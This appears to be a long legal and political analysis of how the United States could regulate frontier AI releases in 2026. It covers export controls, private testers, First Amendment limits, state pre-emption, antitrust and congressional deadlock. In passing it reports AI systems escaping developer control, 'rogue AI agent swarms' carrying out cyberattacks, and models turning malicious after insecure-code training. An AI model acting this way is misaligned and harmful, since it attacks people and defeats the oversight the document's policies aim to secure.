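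No court ruled on whether the order exceeded the department's powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, claiming that it did, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so the next challenger would have to argue that the department had acted entirely outside its statute or had violated the Constitution.

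The third route is the emergency powers law from the tariff case. It lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain exports, so it suits a ban on foreign access better than it suited tariffs. But the president must first declare an emergency that has a foreign source, and the law bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. It also would not cover a dangerous model that an American company offered only to Americans.

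### What a clear grant from Congress would change

A new statute would remove most of this uncertainty. It could, for example, let the Commerce Secretary prohibit anyone from deploying a covered model, whether by publishing its weights or by giving remote access, if the model fails tests that the department has adopted. The statute would have to make the power to block a release unmistakable, but Congress could leave the choice of tests to the department.

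A statute's wording has mattered more since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Until then, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means, though they must still respect a decision by Congress to leave something to the agency. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) quotes the Court's examples, which include statutes that let an agency define a term or that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". If a law bans "unacceptably dangerous" models without saying who defines the term, a judge will decide what it means. If the law also requires the Secretary to define the term by regulation, the judge mainly checks that the Secretary stayed within the law and gave good reasons.

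A statute can grant an agency broad authority and still leave unclear what it can penalise. The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, would have let the government penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it was much less clear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safeguards inadequate. The agency might have tried to settle this by regulation, but Bullock doubts that today's courts would be sympathetic and recommends stating the penalty in the statute.

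Even an agency with clear authority can lose in court if it acts arbitrarily. It has to explain why a test measures the danger, apply the test consistently and respond to important objections. The normal procedure is slow. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and a second White House review of up to 90 days. These steps could take 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. By then developers may have released another generation of models.

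Congress could shorten the rulemaking process by exempting updates to test methods from White House review, or by letting the agency use a new test at once and take comments afterwards. Agencies may already skip the comment period for good cause. A federal appeals court accepted that justification for rules, issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that barred people deemed security risks from holding pilots' licences. But courts read the exception narrowly, so explicit permission in the statute would be safer.

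Congress can no longer rely on an independent commission to keep politics out of decisions about releasing AI systems. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A statute would have to protect the testers' work in other ways, such as by requiring the agency to publish results and give written reasons for every decision, and by creating a right of appeal.

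### Private testers and standards bodies

Many current proposals would give private organisations a role in regulating AI, but the US Constitution doesn't let a private group exercise government power over other people without government supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court has since accepted private bodies that work under an agency's control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telecommunications subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions.

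FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers on which Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed AI body, is the closest test of whether such a body would be lawful. Brokers must join it, and its rules carry the force of law once the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them. When FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, the firm argued that FINRA was unlawful because either it was private and Congress had given it too much power, or it was part of the government and its officials had not been properly appointed.

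In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled narrowly for Alpine, holding that FINRA couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion would have put Alpine out of business at once. FINRA then changed its rules to require that review. On 23 April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* quotes her finding that FINRA "is subordinate to the SEC" and reports that many of FINRA's actions have no legal effect without the SEC's approval.

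Other judges have questioned FINRA's powers. In March 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ban on a company owner who had never registered with FINRA, but suggested that he might have been entitled to a jury if he had asked in time. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* traces that suggestion to a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that the SEC must seek civil penalties for fraud in federal court, with a jury. One of the appeals judges also questioned whether the long history of self-regulation can still justify FINRA's powers, since brokers have had to join a regulator since 1983. In another case that spring, a judge wrote that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design" but dismissed the claim because the SEC had finished its own proceedings before the case reached a judge, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing*. The foundation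 represents the broker in that case, who is appealing.

Under these rulings, the private verifiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act look fairly safe from legal challenge, because they report to the Commerce Secretary and can't stop a release themselves. The private body Hassabis proposed would be more vulnerable to challenge. If its decision to fail a model were enough to block the release, that decision would take effect at once, as Alpine's expulsion would have. The appeals court also stressed that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine, so an AI body that enforced a federal safety law might receive closer scrutiny.

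A statute could deal with most of this by making the private body's verdict only a recommendation. The department would adopt the tests, confirm or reject each failure within a fixed number of days, and hear appeals. It would also have to take complaints about the private body's rules seriously. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the same appeals court sent a case back to the SEC because the agency hadn't properly explained why it refused to change FINRA's arbitration rules. The department should seek any large fine in a federal court. It would need staff who understand the tests to do all this, so using private testers won't save as much public money as their supporters might hope.

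### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech without a strong reason. A developer could argue that a model is a form of speech, much like a book or a computer program.

The argument that code is speech starts with *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. But the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the opinion is not binding precedent. Other appeals courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional, and that the government may regulate what it does. In *Universal City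 Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

Mark and Scher think these cases probably protect training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms. Nobody communicates an idea by choosing the value of one parameter among trillions, and the weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. The opposing view is that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so a court can't neatly separate its function from its expression. A university laboratory that published weights for other scientists to study would have a stronger claim to protection than a company that sold access through its own servers.

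A model's answers raise a separate First Amendment issue, because people use models to write speeches and articles, and the amendment also protects the right to receive speech. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The parties later settled. One trial judge's preliminary view is weak support for a national licensing system, and Mark and Scher sensibly advise drafters to assume that the First Amendment applies.

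### Whether approval is a prior restraint

If a model is speech, a duty to get approval before releasing it looks like a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. Courts are more skeptical of prior restraints than of almost any other restriction on speech. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost because it couldn't show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A trial judge blocked a magazine article about the design of a hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

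Licensing systems face a more practical test. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for:

- clear standards for approval;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last safeguard conflicts with Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which puts the burden on the developer. Courts have relaxed that safeguard in some cases. In a 1990 dispute over licences for adult businesses in Dallas, the Supreme Court's lead opinion did not require the city to go to court to defend each refusal, partly because a business has its own reasons to fight for a licence. If a licensing rule doesn't depend on what people say, the government may not have to provide these safeguards.

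How strictly a court would review a testing rule depends largely on what the tests measure. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures what the model does, so the government would only have to show that the rule substantially serves an important interest. A test of whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen evaluates the content of its answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. A rule against helping people make biological weapons would be much easier to defend than that ban. Rules aimed at the more speculative forms of loss of control could be harder to defend.

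Critics also argue that safety training changes what models say on other subjects, so a compulsory test could censor them indirectly. Training does have such side effects. Researchers have found, for example, that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. But unlike the Chinese rules, a law that requires a model not to help with nerve agents leaves its developer free to decide how the model talks about politics.

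A careful statute would define the danger by specific harmful capabilities, forbid officials to consider the opinions in a model's output, set a short deadline and give the developer a quick hearing before a judge. The "imminent catastrophic risk" standard in the July version of FRONTIER is the safest wording against a court challenge because it is close to the test from the Pentagon Papers case, but it is awkward to use for stopping an unreleased model. Congress may therefore have to choose between a power that officials can use early and one that courts are nearly certain to uphold.

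### When a disclosure duty compels speech

A law that only requires a safety report can also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. Under this test, the state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to tell clients about the state's abortion services.

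Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, matter more for AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation was probably unconstitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law that made websites assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. Under the second law, companies would have sent their reports only to the state, so keeping reports confidential doesn't solve the constitutional problem.

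A developer could argue that SB 53 is similar because it requires a company to give its own opinion about catastrophic risk. The state could reply persuasively that both laws in those cases made companies take positions on lawful but controversial speech. SB 53 instead requires them to assess whether a product could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, which is closer to a drug company's report on side effects. The state's argument is weakest for the parts of SB 53 that require judgement, such as explaining how a company decides that a risk is acceptable.

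The drafter can reduce the risk by asking mainly for facts: which tests the developer ran, what the model scored, who checked the results and which safeguards were on. If a state also wants an opinion on whether the danger is acceptable, it could ask an official or an outside assessor to write one. It should put the factual duties in separate clauses, so that a court can strike down one and leave the rest in force.

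### How far a state can go

A state can regulate safety without permission from Congress, but it has to deal with the federal government and the interests of other states. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered burdensome state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, and the Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the law against deceptive business practices might override state rules that require AI models to change truthful answers.

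The executive order can't override a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with a federal statute, a federal regulation, or the Constitution. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* argues that existing statutes are unlikely to help much. A court may hesitate to read the 1914 act that created the FTC as a decision to displace state rules on modern AI. The major questions doctrine makes it hard for the administration to license models or override state laws without Congress.

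The constitutional argument relies on Congress's power over interstate commerce, which courts read as an implied limit on the states even where Congress has not acted. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming across the country. The Supreme Court ruled for California because the ban treated local and outside farmers alike and a law isn't invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. A company can still argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefit, but the justices disagreed about how to weigh the two.

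California's SB 53 looks fairly secure under the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. It treats developers in Texas and San Francisco alike, and the burden of publishing a framework is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. A developer will object that it can't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rules would apply everywhere, but the Court rejected much the same complaint from pork producers.

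The California bills of December 2026 would be harder to defend. AB 1 would let officials suspend a model's training or internal use, and SB 27 would limit the computing power a company uses for research. If California applied either bill to a data centre in Texas, it would be regulating work in another state that involves no sale to a Californian. The legislature could make the bills easier to defend by tying each duty to models developed, used or sold in California, recording the evidence of danger to residents, and accepting reports that a developer has already written for another state.

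### The three-year pre-emption clause

Congress can settle the conflict by overriding state laws, but it has to specify which ones. The June 2026 draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It would not have overridden laws that apply to businesses generally or laws on what happens after deployment.

Some commentators read the clause as covering only the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks a court would probably read it more broadly. The draft's phrase, "specifically regulating", is narrower than "relating to", which appears in some other federal laws and can cover almost anything connected with the subject. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the subject. No earlier pre-emption law uses the draft's phrase, so judges would have to look at laws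 with similar wording.

Courts would probably ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, but a federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. No such federal law was at issue in the later pork case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). By the reasoning in *Harris*, a state couldn't avoid the AI preemption clause by banning the sale of untested models, because developers could comply only by testing them first.

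The draft also defined "development" broadly enough to include evaluating a model and deciding whether it was safe to deploy. This definition would have covered almost every pre-release rule a state could write. Bullock thinks the clause would also have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child abuse material, and perhaps laws on children's chatbots if companies had to retrain their models to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious, but agrees that many state laws don't clearly separate development from deployment.

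The clause would have blocked new state laws as well as existing ones until the three years ended. Bullock considered this the more serious problem and called the draft harmful overall, although he thought its safety provisions were the best yet proposed in Congress. He would accept a trade in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replace only state rules on the same subjects. The July bill moved in that direction. A drafter could make the trade clearer by listing the state duties that the federal law replaces, and could avoid a possible gap with no rules by delaying pre-emption until the federal duties are in force.

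### When a request becomes coercion

The government can also restrict a release informally, by asking a company to hold it back. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. In the leading case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. According to the complaint, she offered to overlook unrelated violations by an insurer that helped. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the alleged conduct, if true, would be unconstitutional. The same department now houses New York's AI oversight office.

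Judges decide whether a government request is coercive by looking at the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 looks coercive on some of these points, because it came just after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But nobody has produced evidence of an explicit threat.

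OpenAI would also have to show that the government was trying to suppress speech. Officials could answer that they cared only about the model's ability to hack computers. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to argue instead that the government lacked the authority to restrict it, but an informal request gives a judge little to review. Even the formal order against Anthropic involved little procedure. A senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

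The government's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts has produced rulings. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. Rozenshtein called the move "legally dubious".

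Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

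The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. Every developer can influence its models by updating them or changing their safeguards. If that is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the government could use the same reason against any AI company it has a dispute with. A company that expects this will be more reluctant to refuse a voluntary safety review.

Congress could reduce the danger by requiring officials to put every request to delay or limit a release in writing, with a reason and an expiry date, and by letting the developer challenge the request as it would a formal order. It could also forbid officials to consider a company's public statements or its disputes over government contracts. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction. Officials would lose some flexibility, but they could still warn a company confidentially about a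 flaw.

### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

If the government doesn't set a rule, developers might try to agree on one among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to hold back their products is close to what the Act was meant to stop. Arguing that such an agreement protects the public is a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court ruled that an industry may not decide for itself that competition is dangerous.

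On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The claim looks weak if public statements are the subscribers' only evidence. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to give facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The case would be much stronger if the subscribers found private messages in which the companies exchanged release dates or promised to wait for one another.

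Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both are partly right, because companies can usually share information about a dangerous flaw, but a joint decision to delay models carries much more antitrust risk. A 2015 law exempted exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law, and the June draft in the House would have renewed it.

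In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better than an exemption for sharing test methods and warnings, because regulators can issue it quickly and a broad exemption could let the largest developers agree on prices or shut out smaller rivals. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it wouldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing.

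Standards committees can also face antitrust claims. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with people who would vote against plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court let a plastic conduit maker's claim go ahead. A 2004 law reduces the damages a standards body can face if it registers with the government, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. A frontier safety committee with five large developers on it could easily face a similar claim from a start-up or an open-weight developer. Open meetings, published reasons and a government decision on the final limit would make such a claim harder to win.

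A statute that makes every covered developer finish the same tests before release largely avoids the problem, because no developer has to agree with its competitors to wait.

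## Political obstacles to binding rules

Congress could settle most of the legal questions with a clear statute, and most Americans seem to want AI to move more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Yet by then Congress had recessed for the November elections without passing a frontier safety bill.

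### What the polls measure

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The poll measured worry, not support for a particular law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want pre-release tests but care more about jobs or a nearby data centre.

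The election campaign suggests that many voters had those other concerns. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found that their most common theme was the cost of living or corruption in Washington. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

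Politicians can respond to that anger without regulating models. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

### Where the bills stopped

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills get a House vote, opposed new rules. Supporters of regulation had also divided their efforts. In mid-September, the Senate alone had a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators expected none of them to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill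 on Wednesday*).

Most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes. A senator can avoid that hurdle by asking for unanimous consent, but the request fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried this on 29 September with a bill to create an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards. He called the bill "as pared down as possible", but a Republican objected.

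According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal standard had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, that the United States was in an economic and ideological race with China, and that Congress shouldn't legislate hastily or without both parties.

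The complaint about haste had some merit, because Warner's bill didn't yet have a number or a committee hearing. But Cruz ran the committee that could have examined it. Before the August recess, he had cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI bills, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In 2024 he and a few other Republicans also held up bills with broad support in both parties and industry, including one to authorise the government's AI testing centre. He saw the bills as an extension of President Biden's approach, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024).

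Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a different bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account of the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The main dispute was over who would test the models.

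On 10 September the senators seemed close enough to introduce the bill the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). So the senator who blocked Warner's bill was willing to discuss a power to block models, and the two sides were closer on that power than on state laws and testers.

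### The fear of losing to China

Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". He warned that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both positions.

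A review before release is a much smaller restriction than a moratorium, and the delay it causes can be compared with the American lead. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The table shows how much of each lead a review would use up if it delayed release by its full length.

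| Measured lead | 30-day review | 45-day review |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months, general benchmarks | 33% | 49% |
| 6 to 7 months, cybersecurity | 14–16% | 21–25% |

Losing a third or a half of the general lead would be serious, but the developer would lose it only once if it kept training its next model during the review. A lead of 91 days would shrink to 61 and stay there, because every later model would also come out 30 days late. If each review also held up work on the next model, the delays would add up, and three of them would use up almost the whole lead. Much therefore depends on whether the rule lets training continue during a review. Warner's bill, as Roll Call describes it, would give the board access 45 days before release and contains no provision on stopping training.

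Even 30 days is probably an overestimate of the delay, because developers already test models before release and government testers could work at the same time. The lead is also measured by comparing models that customers can use. A review before public release wouldn't stop the developer's own researchers from using a model, or the government if it had access. It would mainly hurt sales and customers who had to wait. A limit on internal use would threaten the lead more.

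Supporters of regulation point out that China has stricter AI rules than the United States. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes that those rules didn't stop Chinese developers from cutting the American lead from a reported several years to months. This is good evidence that binding rules don't always cripple an AI industry. It is weaker evidence about the burden of catastrophic-risk tests, because China's rules mostly concern political content and public chatbots, and Chinese companies might have narrowed the gap faster without them. Still, the American lead shrank while the United States had no federal licensing law, so avoiding such a law didn't preserve it.

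### Small firms and regulatory capture

A second group of opponents worries that the largest companies will write rules only they can afford. Representatives Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, started an Innovators Caucus in September to involve small AI businesses in work on a federal framework (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

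Some of the best evidence for this worry comes from privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites through the start of the EU's data protection regulation in 2018. Within a week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European users. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

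Something similar could happen in AI if a hospital or bank decided that a famous laboratory was the safest supplier. But the privacy regulation applied to firms of every size, whereas the American frontier laws exempt smaller developers from most of their requirements. California's law is also too new for anyone to know whether it has affected competition, so the harm to small firms from AI safety rules is still only a prediction.

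The large companies don't behave as if strict rules would obviously benefit them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the biggest donors to a campaign network that wants light regulation. So are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in start-ups and have more reason to fear rules that favour established companies. Anthropic funds the side that wants stricter regulation, which fits the suspicion of regulatory capture better, but the company may also believe what it says about the risks.

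### One national rule

Cruz and much of the industry want a single federal standard so that developers don't face 50 different sets of rules. Complying with different state laws is currently a modest burden for frontier developers, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are very similar. The burden would grow if California passed its December bills, which go much further.

Critics of pre-emption will accept a national rule only if it is strong. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes pre-emption if the federal standard is too weak. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals made the same argument in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

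The letter's signatories demanded, at a minimum, that the government set mandatory safety standards, that independent evaluators examine models before both internal and external deployment, and that states be able to add stricter rules. They wrote that Congress shouldn't "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

Congress had already tried to override state laws without offering much in return. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants to satisfy a Senate rule that limits such bills to budget matters. Opponents warned that states could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband money, and a compromise with the Republican Marsha Blackburn fell apart, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium,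 as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported.

Since then, anyone who wants pre-emption has had to offer a federal safety law with it. That gives the industry a reason to negotiate, but it also explains much of the deadlock. Developers may prefer today's state laws to a strict federal law, and safety groups may prefer them to a weak one, so both can accept having no federal bill.

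### Companies that ask for a law and dispute its terms

The informal reviews of June 2026 gave the industry a new reason to want legislation. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process" instead of one-off decisions. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that other industry representatives were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

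A company can want a predictable process and still resist a strict one. Anthropic has asked for binding rules more insistently than its main rivals, yet Hashim thinks its draft bill could close off stronger regulation later. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' deal on hold. If that is right, Anthropic helped delay the most promising bill of the year. The report doesn't establish whether Anthropic thought the bill was too strict, too weak or badly written.

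Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. The same pressure affects their lobbying, because just before a stock market listing, delaying a flagship product by a month costs far more than endorsing regulation in general terms.

### Campaign money

The companies' disagreement also extended to the elections through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, the network that Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz support, wants light national rules that override state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from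 Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The two networks fought their biggest battle over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost even though more of this money was spent for him than against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation.

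Both networks then grew cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

These results are weak evidence about the political power of AI money. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Republicans lost nationwide that night. The money may also have influenced legislators before the election. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and was modeled on a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024. A legislator who saw that could have dropped a bill without ever being targeted by an ad, and spending records wouldn't show it. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress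 to fear the industry's groups less from now on.

### What has moved legislators

Incidents have done more than polls to get legislators' attention. Solender points out that Congress passes most of its large bipartisan laws after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) say the Senate talks on AI began largely because of a resignation at Anthropic. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger, and asked for a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme.

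After an incident, Congress has a short time in which it can pass a bill, but only if one is ready. After the summer's attacks, it had at least half a dozen bills and no agreement on which to choose. The White House accord then gave leaders who were reluctant to legislate an alternative to cite. On the day Cruz objected, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation.

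State laws put steadier pressure on Congress because they don't fade from the news. Each new law makes a federal standard more valuable to developers, and makes it harder to persuade states that have already acted to accept a weak standard. By December, none of the three main federal bills would have overridden stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

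### What the new Congress changes

Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Cruz and Johnson will lose their most effective means of stopping bills. Cantwell is the obvious candidate to succeed Cruz as committee chair. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

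Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so a majority still isn't enough. The day after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. If so, and if every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators. Hawley already supports mandatory testing before deployment, so getting four looks achievable.

A veto would be much harder to overcome. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to vote against their own president. If Trump neither signed nor vetoed the bill, it would become law after ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress was still in session. Congress could also attach the rules to a defence or budget bill that he was reluctant to veto.

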